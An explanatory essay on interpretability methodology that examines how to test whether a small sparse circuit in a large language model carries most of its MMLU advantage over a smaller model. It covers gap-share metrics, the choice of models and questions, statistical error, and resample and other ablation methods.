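# How much of a large language model's advantage over a small one is carried by a small sparse circuit

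## The question, where it came from, and what is needed to follow it

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers train models in many sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Larger models generally answer more questions correctly. MMLU, a test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, contains many questions that a large model gets right and a small one gets wrong.

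A large model's advantage over a small one could be spread thinly across the whole large model. It could also come from a small part of it, with the rest handling things the small model does about as well, such as grammar. A fairly direct test is to keep a small part of the large model running, replace the internal signals everywhere else with signals from unrelated prompts, and measure how much of the advantage remains.

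The proposal comes from *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the forum LessWrong about the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that a person can follow. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris were sceptical of this attempt, while Nanda, who works in the field, defended it. Shlegeris suggested that the junior researchers Nanda was mentoring take a task at which a big model is vastly better than a small one, work out how the big model does it, and add that mechanism to the small model to close 80% of the gap. Nanda restated this in terms closer to existing methods. He proposed finding a task that small models cannot do, such as hard MMLU questions, and looking for a circuit in the large model that keeps 80% of its lead when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Shlegeris accepted the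 restatement, although cutting down a large model and improving a small one are different experiments.

Nearly three years later, nobody seems to have published the whole experiment for two models of different sizes. The existing evidence is mostly indirect, and understanding it requires some technical terms.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models today are transformers, and most circuit research relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding step then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with two halves. In the attention half, several attention heads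 work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. The other half is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately using simple units called neurons.

Each half adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. The resulting running sum, which passes up through the model, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts this sum into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

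```
text -> tokens -> embedding
                     |
          residual stream (a running sum)
                     |
      layer 1:   + attention heads   + MLP layer
      layer 2:   + attention heads   + MLP layer
      ...
                     |
      unembedding -> logits -> probability of each next token
```

Researchers score the output by accuracy or by loss. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct option gets the highest score. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer, so lower is better and zero means certainty in the right answer. A model can be accurate and still have a high loss. If it puts 30% on the correct option and splits the rest evenly among the other three, it has answered correctly, but its loss is 1.20, not much better than the 1.39 it would get by giving each option 25%. Nanda's 80% refers to loss,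 but people usually report MMLU results as accuracy.

A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can replace separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Each component's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so an experimenter can also replace one term of that sum for a single receiving component. The connection from one component's output to another's input is called an edge. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) treat each head and each MLP layer as one component and count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is small by current standards. One percent of the Llama model's edges is still nearly 4,000.

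A circuit is a subset of a model's components or edges that someone claims is enough for a task. The rest of the model is the complement. Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs) so that it no longer carries information about the current prompt. In Nanda's version, resample ablation, the replacement is the same component's activation on another prompt.

### Why the gap and not the total

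Interpretability researchers usually ablate part of a model, then score an explanation of that part by how much of the lost performance it recovers. Nanda's best example in the dialogue was an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words from earlier in the text. His students' explanation of that head recovered 77% of its effect, and a stricter version recovered 30 to 40%.

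Shlegeris objected to using a model whose activations have been replaced with their averages as the baseline, because such a model is so bad that almost anything looks good by comparison. From that baseline, he said, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4. Nanda conceded that basic syntax alone greatly reduces loss. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score a high percentage while including only what a much weaker model also has.

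Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 loses the whole improvement over GPT-3.5 if it recovers less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance on ordinary web text, measured from a baseline that uses only the frequencies of single words or word pairs. He called the figure a ballpark and said he should double-check it. He worried that an explanation at 90% might cover only the parts of the model that nobody had safety concerns about, and he wanted something like 99%.

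A measurement published the next year shows the same effect, though it did not test a circuit. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) took GPT-4's residual stream activations five-sixths of the way through its layers and replaced them with approximations from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of active units. On a scale where setting those activations to zero scores 0% and the original GPT-4 scores 100%, the patched model scored 98.2%. Its loss nonetheless matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget. The score's closeness to Greenblatt's 98% is partly a coincidence, because zeroing the residual stream does extreme damage and so raises the score more than his word-frequency baseline would.

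Nanda suggested measuring the share of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 instead. Shlegeris answered that this was "just a rescaling", which is arithmetically correct. If the small model already scores 98% on the old scale, recovering 80% of the remaining two points means reaching 99.6%. The new scale makes a failure visible, but the circuit still has to perform just as well.

The choice of task changes how demanding the standard is. On questions where the small model can only guess, recovering 80% of the large model's lead means recovering roughly 80% of its performance above guessing. This is the reason for using hard MMLU questions. Greenblatt gave an example from programming. If GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation that preserved a 40% success rate, and so two-thirds of the lead, would impress him. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher,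 argued in the comments that performance on all of web text does not matter when judging an explanation of a narrow task. Greenblatt agreed, but warned that success on such tasks is easily lost when a model is altered in this way, so he expected keeping 80% of it to be much harder than keeping 80% of the performance on web text.

Researchers still use the older starting point, the fully ablated model, to judge circuits. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searches for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B and accepts those that cover a set fraction of the distance from the fully ablated model to the full model. A circuit can pass this test without carrying anything that a smaller model lacks.

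Nanda also thought that most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a limited number of places where the larger model is right and the smaller one wrong, and much less from a slight improvement everywhere. If so, there is something discrete to look for. He cited, from memory, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), who recorded the loss of Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, on about ten million tokens. They found that larger models predict a growing share of tokens almost perfectly, but that on most tokens the loss falls at several model sizes and not in one jump, which fits Nanda's picture less well. They conjecture that a token with one sharp drop depends on a single newly learned skill and that a token with a gradual decline depends on many. If that holds, the questions that flip suddenly from wrong to right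 between two model sizes are the most likely to have a compact circuit behind them. However, their largest model had 6.4 billion parameters, and Nanda noted that the models in the paper were much smaller than GPT-3.5.

### What the participants expected

Nanda expected a trade-off between circuit size and recovered performance. A large enough circuit must reach 80%, since the whole model reaches 100%, so the question was whether a small one would. He was more hopeful about multiple-choice questions than about other tasks, because the jump in performance from small to large models is big there, but he said he was not very optimistic. He mainly worried that answering such questions draws on factual knowledge in general, which is probably spread across many MLP layers.

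Greenblatt expected Nanda to fail and thought the project was far harder than anything the field had done. Shlegeris also suspected that Nanda would fail, but encouraged him to try because one of Nanda's favourite arguments for the field seemed to depend on the outcome.

None of them said in the dialogue how small a circuit must be to count as small. They would presumably all accept one with 1% of the edges and reject one with 60%, but they set no cutoff in between, so an experiment that found a circuit with 15% could restart the argument.

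Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a more general reason for pessimism in the comments. He wrote that with existing methods, a circuit that recovers 99% of the loss has to include a large fraction of the model, and he guessed that this reflects real messiness in the models that better methods will not remove. John Wentworth, who had started the thread, attributed the problem to primitive methods and expected better ones to fix it. Shah's observation is about recovering 99% of the loss, so it matters a lot for web text, where the small model already does so well, and less for hard questions, where recovering 80% of the large model's lead is a lower bar.

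Even a clear failure could be interpreted in different ways. Nanda pointed out that any ablation puts a model into states that don't occur in normal use, so some of the lost performance may come from the ablation itself and not from the missing parts. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this, and thought the obvious interpretation of a lower score was that the hypothesis about the model was wrong.

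A positive result would show where the large model's advantage sits, but researchers might still not understand how the circuit works. Shlegeris objected to treating the matter as a search for a sparse set of parts, because even if only a few heads matter, someone still has to show what they do. Nanda agreed. In his view, the output of ACDC, an algorithm that prunes a model's edges automatically, was no explanation until somebody attached meanings to the parts and to the signals between them. Locating the advantage is less ambitious than what the field hopes to achieve, but it is much easier to check.

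### Sufficient, necessary, and for how many questions

A circuit is sufficient for a task if the model still performs the task when everything else is ablated, and necessary if performance collapses when the circuit alone is ablated. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies both tests to GPT-2 small, switching off the units outside the selected set to test sufficiency and the selected units to test necessity. Nanda's proposal is a test of sufficiency.

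A component can easily be necessary without being sufficient, or part of a sufficient set without being necessary. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this with logic gates. Suppose components A and B both feed C, which produces the answer. If C needs both inputs, A is necessary, but A and C are not sufficient without B. If C needs only one input, A and C are sufficient together, but ablating A changes nothing because B still supplies the signal. Real models contain arrangements of the second kind. Some attention heads contribute little until an experimenter disables another head, then make up for part of the loss, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

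In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the median circuit across 16 simple story prompts needed only 12 neurons to reproduce at least 95% of the model's prediction, by the paper's measure. For some prompts, removing the circuit left much of the predicted word's probability intact, so other routes through the model also supported that word. A circuit that keeps 80% of a large model's lead over a small one might likewise be one of several that do.

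Tsui and colleagues give the example of a server that fails if its power supply dies, if both of its mirrored disks die, or if one disk and the processor die. Each of these sets of faults is enough to bring the server down, and every fault in a set is needed for that set to be enough. The sets differ in size, and some overlap. It therefore makes little sense to ask for "the" cause of failure, and it may make just as little sense to ask for "the" circuit behind a correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest sufficient set. A successful search gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, but a failed search shows little, since a better one might have succeeded.

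It also matters how many questions one circuit has to cover. Researchers find a per-question circuit for a single question, whereas a shared circuit stays fixed over a whole set of questions. Wu and Barez call these query circuits and capability circuits. If a model stores what it has learned about sarcoidosis in one place and what it has learned about contract law in another, each question could have its own tiny circuit, but a circuit that covered all of MMLU would have to include every such place and might amount to most of the model. Nanda's worry about scattered knowledge therefore applies mainly to shared circuits. He considered falling back on a specific pair of prompts, but saw that any single prompt also triggers irrelevant behavior, such as a bias toward the more common of two names, which cancels out only over many prompts.

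A circuit for a single question can be harder to find than one shared across many questions. Wu and Barez compared the two kinds on a task in which the model reads, for example, that John and Mary went to a store and John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and has to supply "Mary". With circuits limited to 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, about 3% of the total, the shared circuit recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance over the whole set, while the per-question circuits averaged below 50% on their own questions. They attribute this to the search method, which scores edges using estimates that are noisy for a single question but more reliable when averaged over many. But every question in that set calls for the same skill, and MMLU questions have much less in common.

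## Choosing the models and questions, and measuring the gap

Whichever kind of circuit an experimenter wants, the work begins with two intact models and a list of questions. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a small and a large model from one family, with similar training data. Both must be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, because ablation requires access to a model's internals.
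2. Choose questions that the large model answers better than the small one.
3. Score both models on them. The difference is the gap.
4. Search the large model for a circuit, using only some of the questions.
5. Ablate the complement, score what is left on the other questions, and work out how much of the gap remains.

Mistakes in the first three steps are easy to make and hard to spot afterwards, because the final result is a single percentage that doesn't show the scores used to calculate it.

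### Two models from one family

If two models differ in training data as well as in size, the gap between them may have little to do with size. Alibaba's Qwen3 family avoids most of this problem. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it includes six dense models (models that use all their parameters on every token), and the developers trained all of them on one dataset of 36 trillion tokens. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. These are the scores of the base versions, before any training as chat assistants:

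| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 16 | 52.81 | 24.74 | 26.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 16 | 62.63 | 36.76 | 28.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 | 72.99 | 50.58 | 36.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 | 76.89 | 56.73 | 44.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 40 | 81.05 | 61.03 | 39.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 64 | 83.61 | 65.54 | 49.49 |

MMLU-Pro and GPQA are harder tests of academic knowledge and reasoning than MMLU. On MMLU, Qwen3 8B leads Qwen3 1.7B by 14.3 points, so the two are a reasonable pair for a first attempt. The 32B model leads the 0.6B model by 30.8 points, but a bigger model is harder to experiment on. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Qwen3 for studying the effects of size because its sizes rise smoothly, whereas Llama, the main alternative, jumps from 8B to 70B.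 It also reports that hardware limits often made 70B and even 32B models difficult to work with.

The 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same numbers of layers and heads, as do the 4B and 8B models. All the heads have the same internal width. The larger model in each pair has longer residual stream vectors, and its advantage cannot come from extra layers or heads because it has none.

Base models suit this experiment better than chat models. Qwen3's developers trained the smaller chat models to imitate larger ones, so the gap between two chat models partly reflects how well the imitation worked. Developers also revise chat models after release. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 79.5 for the original Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, when the model answers without reasoning at length. A later release of the 4B model scores 84.2, so comparing these two would show the smaller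 model ahead.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family with base models at 7B and 32B. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data as well as the parameters, so an experimenter could search the data for the test questions. Finding them would suggest that the large model may have memorized the answers, which is a different kind of advantage from knowing the subject. Two sizes are enough to measure a gap but too few to show how performance rises with size, a trend that is useful later.

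### Questions that separate the two models

Much circuit research uses tasks that would be useless here because they show no gap between large and small models. The best-known is the John and Mary completion task described earlier. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, points out that even small models do this task accurately, which is partly why researchers have studied it so much.

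Questions can also be too hard to separate two models. *Encyclo-K* (2025) tests models on questions that each combine several statements of knowledge. When the Qwen3 models answer without reasoning first, the 4B model scores 18.18% and the 14B model 17.98%. The 32B model reaches 27.81%, so the test separates models, but only from a certain size up. An experimenter has to score both models on the chosen questions and can't assume that a model three times as large will do better.

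The answer format also affects what the gap measures. For the MMLU scores in the table, the Qwen Team put five solved examples in the prompt and had the model answer directly. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The gap between the 1.7B and 8B models is larger on MMLU-Pro (20 points), but each word of written reasoning takes at least one more run through the network. A circuit would have to get through hundreds of runs without a serious error, and the gap would reflect reasoning skill as well as knowledge. With direct answers, the experimenter needs only a single run and can compare the scores the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. Even then, the large model may be ahead partly because it is better at turning what it knows into a letter.

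### Faithfulness and gap share

Two formulas put the circuit's score on a scale:

```
faithfulness   F = (circuit - ablated) / (large - ablated)
gap share      G = (circuit - small)   / (large - small)
```

"Ablated" is the large model's score with every component ablated, and the other names are the scores of the circuit, the small model and the full large model. The formulas work for both accuracy and loss, because the minus signs cancel for loss. The numbers in this table are invented. The first two rows show accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, and the other two show loss on ordinary text.

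| Measure | Ablated | Small | Large | Circuit | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 80% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 25% | 60% | 75% | 72% | 94% | 80% |
| Loss | 10 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.76 | 80% | −42% |
| Loss | 10 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.42 | 97% | 80% |

A faithfulness of 80% can overstate how much of the large model's advantage a circuit keeps. A circuit with that score has kept only a third of the large model's lead in accuracy, and its loss is worse than the small model's.

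The two scales differ only in their zero point. If s is the faithfulness that the small model would score, then F = s + G × (1 − s). Shlegeris's remark that the gap is a rescaling follows from this formula. In the accuracy example s is 70%, so a circuit must score above 70% faithfulness to keep any of the lead. In the loss example it must score above 86%.

Gap share has the practical advantage of not depending on how badly the fully ablated model performs. If a gentler ablation had given that model a loss of 5 instead of 10, the circuit with a loss of 3.76 would have a faithfulness of 44% instead of 80%, even though it performed the same. Its gap share would still be −42%.

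For the Qwen3 pair, if the fully ablated model guesses, a gap share of 80% means an accuracy of 74.0% and a faithfulness of about 95%. The same gap share requires less faithfulness when the small model is weaker. The Qwen Team also tested Google's Gemma 3 base models on MMLU and recorded 26.26 for the 1B model and 59.51 for the 4B model. The 1B model is barely above guessing, so a gap share of 80% for this pair needs a faithfulness of only 81%. Of the pairs in these scores, this one is closest to Nanda's task that small models cannot do. But Qwen3-0.6B is even smaller and scores 52.81, so the Gemma 1B model's low score may be due more to the lettered format than to missing knowledge. An experimenter would also have to check that Google trained the two Gemma models in comparable ways.

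AI safety researchers already use a ratio of the same form for a different purpose. In weak-to-strong experiments, they train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measure how far it outperforms the weaker model. Burns and colleagues introduced the ratio in 2023 as "performance gap recovered", and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula. On this scale, the weak model is at 0% and a strong model trained on correct answers is at 100%. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) rewrites the formula with prediction error in place of accuracy, much as one would for loss.

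*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls this ratio invalid when the weak model beats the strong one, as would happen with the mismatched Qwen3 chat models. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) mostly reports plain accuracy, because its authors found no meaningful insight in how the ratio differed between weak models. Both problems are good reasons to publish all four raw scores alongside any gap share.

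### Accuracy, probability or training compute

Accuracy is easy to understand but crude. If ablation cuts the probability of the correct option from 90% to 40%, and no other option gets more than 30%, accuracy does not change. The log-probability of the correct option (the negative of the loss) falls from −0.11 to −0.92. It also reflects small improvements on questions that the circuit still gets wrong, which helps when comparing many candidate circuits.

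Loss can also be misleading on multiple-choice questions, because it falls even when a model learns only the answer format. A model that spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the four letters, and the other 99% over irrelevant words, has a loss of 6.0. If it learns that the answer must be one of the four letters and spreads all its probability evenly over them, its loss falls to 1.39, although it still does no better than chance at choosing among them. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 100% before computing the loss removes this effect.

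Overconfidence is harder to deal with. Suppose a large model is right on 75% of the questions, with 99% confidence, and gives the correct option a probability of 0.1% on the rest. Its average loss is 1.73, which is worse than guessing. A small model that is right on only 60%, and gives the correct option a probability of 50% when it is right and 15% when it is wrong, has a loss of 1.17. These numbers are invented and rather extreme, but they show that accuracy and loss can rank two models differently. It makes sense to compute the gap both ways before searching for a circuit. If the results conflict badly, the pair of models or the questions are a poor choice.

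Neither measure shows how hard the last few points were to get. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that a linear scale is misleading for this reason. Going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model learns the easy regularities of text early in training, and each later improvement takes much more training. A method that captured only a tenth of what the model had learned might therefore raise the loss by a fraction of a unit. He is especially critical of percentages of loss recovered, because nobody can interpret them without knowing the original model's loss and the baseline. Papers do not always report these, he notes.

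The alternative is to convert the score into training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training a model. To do this, one plots the losses of a series of models trained with increasing compute and finds the point on the curve that matches the altered model's loss. Greenblatt recommended this in the 2023 dialogue, and added that he would be very impressed if anyone could explain all the components of GPT-2 medium well enough to match GPT-2 small, which would be a gap share of zero in the terms used here.

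Gao and colleagues used the same conversion the following year for GPT-4, after inserting their sparse autoencoder, which had 16 million units. The altered GPT-4 matched a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so both would score 98.2% on the older scale. If the smaller model had been the small model of the pair, the altered GPT-4's gap share would have been zero. Gao and colleagues also replaced activations at only one point in the network, whereas a circuit experiment replaces them in every layer.

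Gap share is a linear scale too, so part of Bushnaq's objection applies to it. The Qwen3 scores show roughly how much. All the models saw the same amount of text, so training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The 4B model used about half as much compute as the 8B model, yet its MMLU score is 73% of the way from the 1.7B model's score to the 8B model's. By interpolation, a circuit with a gap share of 80% would perform like a model of about 4.8 billion parameters, trained with around 60% of the 8B model's compute. So reaching Nanda's 80% would be a real achievement for this pair, but the circuit would still lack a good deal of what the 8B model gained from its extra training.

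The compute conversion needs a series of comparable models, and even Qwen3 offers only six points for the curve. On a narrow set of questions, the curve may also jump, since larger models seem to acquire some abilities abruptly. For a first experiment, gap share in accuracy is probably the best main measure, reported alongside the compute conversion to check how much it overstates the circuit's contribution.

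### Questions chosen for the gap exaggerate it

Keeping only the questions that the large model got right and the small one got wrong produces a large gap, 100% to 0%, but both scores are partly due to luck.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 four-option questions, both models know the answers to 467, only the large model knows another 200, and neither knows the remaining 333. Each guesses when it doesn't know. The large model then scores 75% and the small one 60%, as in the example above. The large model is right and the small one wrong on about 212 questions. The large model knew the answers to about 150 of these and guessed the other 62 correctly. On new questions with the same mix as these 212, the large model would score about 78% and the small one 25%, so the real gap is about 53 points rather than the 100 measured on the selected questions.

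This distorts the gap share in both directions. A circuit that guesses at random will be right on a quarter of the selected questions, for a gap share of 25%. A circuit that retains all of the large model's knowledge, but whose guesses happen to differ, will score 78% and narrowly miss Nanda's threshold. Running the models again doesn't reveal the problem, because a model that always picks its highest-scoring option repeats its lucky guesses.

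The solution is to choose on one sample and measure on another. An experimenter could use half of MMLU to find the subjects in which the large model is furthest ahead, then measure the gap in those subjects on the other half. The first half can also be used for the circuit search. An experimenter who needs individual questions could select them with the options in one order, then reword the questions and reorder the options before measuring, so that most guesses are made afresh. Either way, the gap will be much smaller than 100 points, and both models will probably still answer many of the same questions correctly.

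### How many questions it takes

A test is a sample of the questions one could have asked, so every score has some error. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the standard error, a typical size for that error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 72% on 1,000 questions, it is about 1.4 percentage points. When the gap is 15 points, dividing by the gap turns this into more than 9 points of gap share, so a measured gap share of 80% would be compatible with anything from about 60% to nearly 100%.

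With 100 questions, the error in the gap share is about 30 points, which makes the result almost meaningless. With 10,000 it falls to 3 points, but few experiments will have that many questions left after setting some aside for selection and search. A wider gap reduces the error as much as a longer test does. The 32B model leads the 14B model by only 2.6 points on MMLU, so even 1,000 questions would leave an error of over 45 points for that pair.

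Published scores contain this kind of noise. In the table above, the 8B model scores 44.44 on GPQA and the 14B model scores 39.90. All the GPQA scores in the table correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 198, so the difference is nine questions. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the larger model's lower score could easily be due to chance.

When the gap between two models is small, small changes in accuracy cause large changes in the share of the gap recovered. In one experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% and the strong one 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 points, so each point of accuracy changed the performance gap recovered by 12 points. Across training settings, accuracy ranged from 12.0% to 21.8%, and the performance gap recovered ranged from 7% to 127%. Some of that range surely reflects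 real differences between the settings. But the accuracies all move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 questions, and on a test of that length one standard error would be about 22 points of performance gap recovered.

The error for a circuit can be smaller than these figures suggest, because the circuit and the full model answer the same questions. An easy sample raises both scores, so much of its effect cancels when they are compared. Suppose that on 6% of 1,000 questions only the full model is right, and on 3% only the circuit is. Their scores then differ by 3 points, with a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with about 2 for two separate samples. If the gap between the large and small models is 15 points, a standard error of 0.9 points equals 6 percentage points of gap share.

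The gap in the denominator is also uncertain. A simple way to account for all the uncertainty at once is to draw a new set of questions at random from the ones tested, allowing repeats, and recompute the gap share from all three scores, repeating this a few thousand times. The spread of the results is the error to report. If it runs from 50% to 110%, the experimenter needs more questions or a wider gap before a circuit search is worthwhile.

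## Isolating the circuit by resample ablation

Once the gap is wide enough to measure, the experimenter needs to run the large model with only the circuit working. Nanda proposed resample ablation, in which the circuit runs normally while the rest of the model repeats its activations from a different prompt. Methods that search for circuits also rely on this operation.

### The procedure

The experimenter needs a mask (a list of which components or edges to keep and which to ablate), a target question, and reference prompts that supply the replacement activations.

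1. Run the full model on the target question and record its answer, for comparison.
2. Run the full model on one reference prompt and save every component's output at every token position.
3. Run the model on the target question again. At each ablated component, throw away the output and insert the saved one.
4. Let the circuit's components compute as usual on whatever reaches them, which is a mixture of signals from both prompts.
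5. Read the scores for A, B, C and D at the last position.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with many reference prompts and average the results.

The parameters stay fixed throughout. The embedding also counts as a component, and the mask has to keep it because the circuit would otherwise not receive the question.

When the mask lists whole components, an ablated component sends its reference output to everything downstream, and a circuit component sends its live output (the one from the current run) to everything downstream. When the mask lists edges, one component can do both. Suppose a head feeds an MLP layer and a later head, and the mask keeps only the edge to the MLP layer. The MLP layer then receives the head's live output, while the later head receives the reference output. In general:

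```
input to a component =  live outputs, summed over the incoming edges that the mask keeps
                      + reference outputs, summed over the incoming edges that the mask cuts
```

Ablating edges is the stricter test because it stops circuit components from passing information along connections outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits by setting everything else to zero. In models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed between 35% and 90% when the test kept all the outgoing edges of the selected components, but fell to at most 0.5% when it cut every edge outside the circuit.

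Nanda's test requires ablating the complement of the circuit. If we instead run the reference prompt and insert the circuit's activations from the target question, the signal from the target question can travel through edges outside the circuit, because the rest of the model is still running and can use it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out this problem in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*.

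### A chemistry question with a history question as reference

Here are two questions in the same format. The correct answers are C and B.

```
TARGET                                   REFERENCE
Which element is the most                Which treaty ended the Thirty
electronegative?                         Years' War?
A. Oxygen                                A. Treaty of Utrecht
B. Chlorine                              B. Peace of Westphalia
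C. Fluorine                              C. Treaty of Tordesillas
D. Nitrogen                              D. Treaty of Versailles
Answer:                                  Answer:
```

The complement behaves as if the model were answering the history question. Anything the two prompts share survives, including English grammar, the four lettered options, and the prediction that a single letter follows "Answer:", so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. The ablation removes whatever is specific to the target, such as the subject, the names of the elements, any knowledge of electronegativity, and the letter C.

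Resample ablation also adds information about treaties to the ablated components. The later ones push the output towards B, and the circuit has to outweigh that push.

Suppose the logits from the circuit and the complement add up, although in a real model the two interact. To use made-up numbers, the circuit adds 2 to the logit for C, and the complement adds 3 to the logit for the letter that was correct in the reference prompt.

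| Source of the complement's activations | A | B | C | D | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History question with answer B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Another question with answer C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 98% |
| Average over many questions | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 71% |

If the reference answers are spread evenly over the four letters, this circuit picks C with only a quarter of the reference prompts. Its accuracy is then 25%, the same as guessing, even though it favors C every time. If it added 4 instead of 2, it would always be right.

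The order of averaging therefore matters. Scoring each run and then averaging the scores gives 25%. Averaging the four probabilities over all the reference prompts before picking the most likely letter gives 43% for C and 19% for each of the others, so the question counts as correct. The second method shows whether the circuit carries the information at all. The first shows whether the circuit can answer the question despite interference, and is probably the fairer comparison with the small model, which is run only once per question. Published results should make clear which method they use.

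### Choosing the reference prompts

The reference answers need to be balanced across the letters. If the reference prompts never share the target's correct letter, the complement always pushes towards a wrong answer, and the fully ablated model scores close to 0% instead of 25%. If they always share the correct letter, the complement supplies the answer and any circuit will score well.

The content of the reference prompts determines how much work is left for the circuit:

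| Reference prompts | What the circuit gets for free | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The same question with the options reordered | Subject, facts and layout | The letter |
| Other questions in the same subject | Subject and layout | The relevant fact and the letter |
| Questions in another subject | Layout | Subject, fact and letter |
| Ordinary text | Some general grammar | All of the above, plus the layout |

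Reordering the options would make the experiment pointless, because components that retrieve the fact about fluorine would do much the same on both prompts. They could be in the complement and still supply the fact. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this a partial ablation, because the replacement depends on the target prompt and may contain information about it. In a total ablation, the replacement is independent of the target prompt.

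Questions from another subject are a sensible default source for the resampled activations, although they supply the multiple-choice format to the circuit. For the Qwen3 pair, this matters little because the small model presumably handles the format well enough that little of the gap depends on it. For the Gemma 3 pair, the small model may be failing at the format, so the circuit would get credit for part of the gap that the resampled activations closed. Resampling from ordinary text avoids this, but the circuit must then include components for reading multiple-choice questions, which makes it larger for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

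Resample ablation replaces activations position by position, so prompts of different lengths complicate it. Li and Janson pad short reference prompts at the start and use only the first part of long ones. With a multiple-choice question, cutting off the end would give the position where the model answers an activation from the middle of the reference question. Using reference prompts of equal length or aligning them from the end would be safer.

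Even then, most of the words won't match. Li and Janson found that resample ablation did relatively little damage on a task where all the prompts follow one template ("The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18"), and much more on the John and Mary task, whose prompts differ in sentence structure. They attribute this to mismatched words, since an activation at one position also carries information about the words around it. MMLU questions differ from one another even more, so some of the damage would come from mismatched words rather than missing knowledge.

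### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

Resample ablation has three main competitors:

| Ablation | Replacement | What it leaves in place | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Nothing | The model may fail only because zero is an unusual value |
| Mean | The average over the reference prompts | What the reference prompts share | The average may be a value the component never produces |
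| Resample | The value on one reference prompt | What the two prompts share, plus the reference prompt's own content | Wrong information may drown out the circuit |
| Optimal | A constant tuned to do the least damage | Whatever constant signal helps most on the task | The constant may trigger mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use |

Zero ablation is the simplest method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it but notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Mean ablation is common in current work. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it on everything outside the circuit.

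Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces each ablated component's activation with a constant, chosen by gradient descent to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the full model. They argue that replacing an activation can do harm through deletion, which removes information the model needed, or through spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the prompt look like a different one or contradict what the rest of the model is computing. They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information is deleted, the model should give each answer 50% probability, for a loss of 0.69. If the component instead carries its value for the other input, the model gives the wrong answer 100% probability and the loss is infinite.

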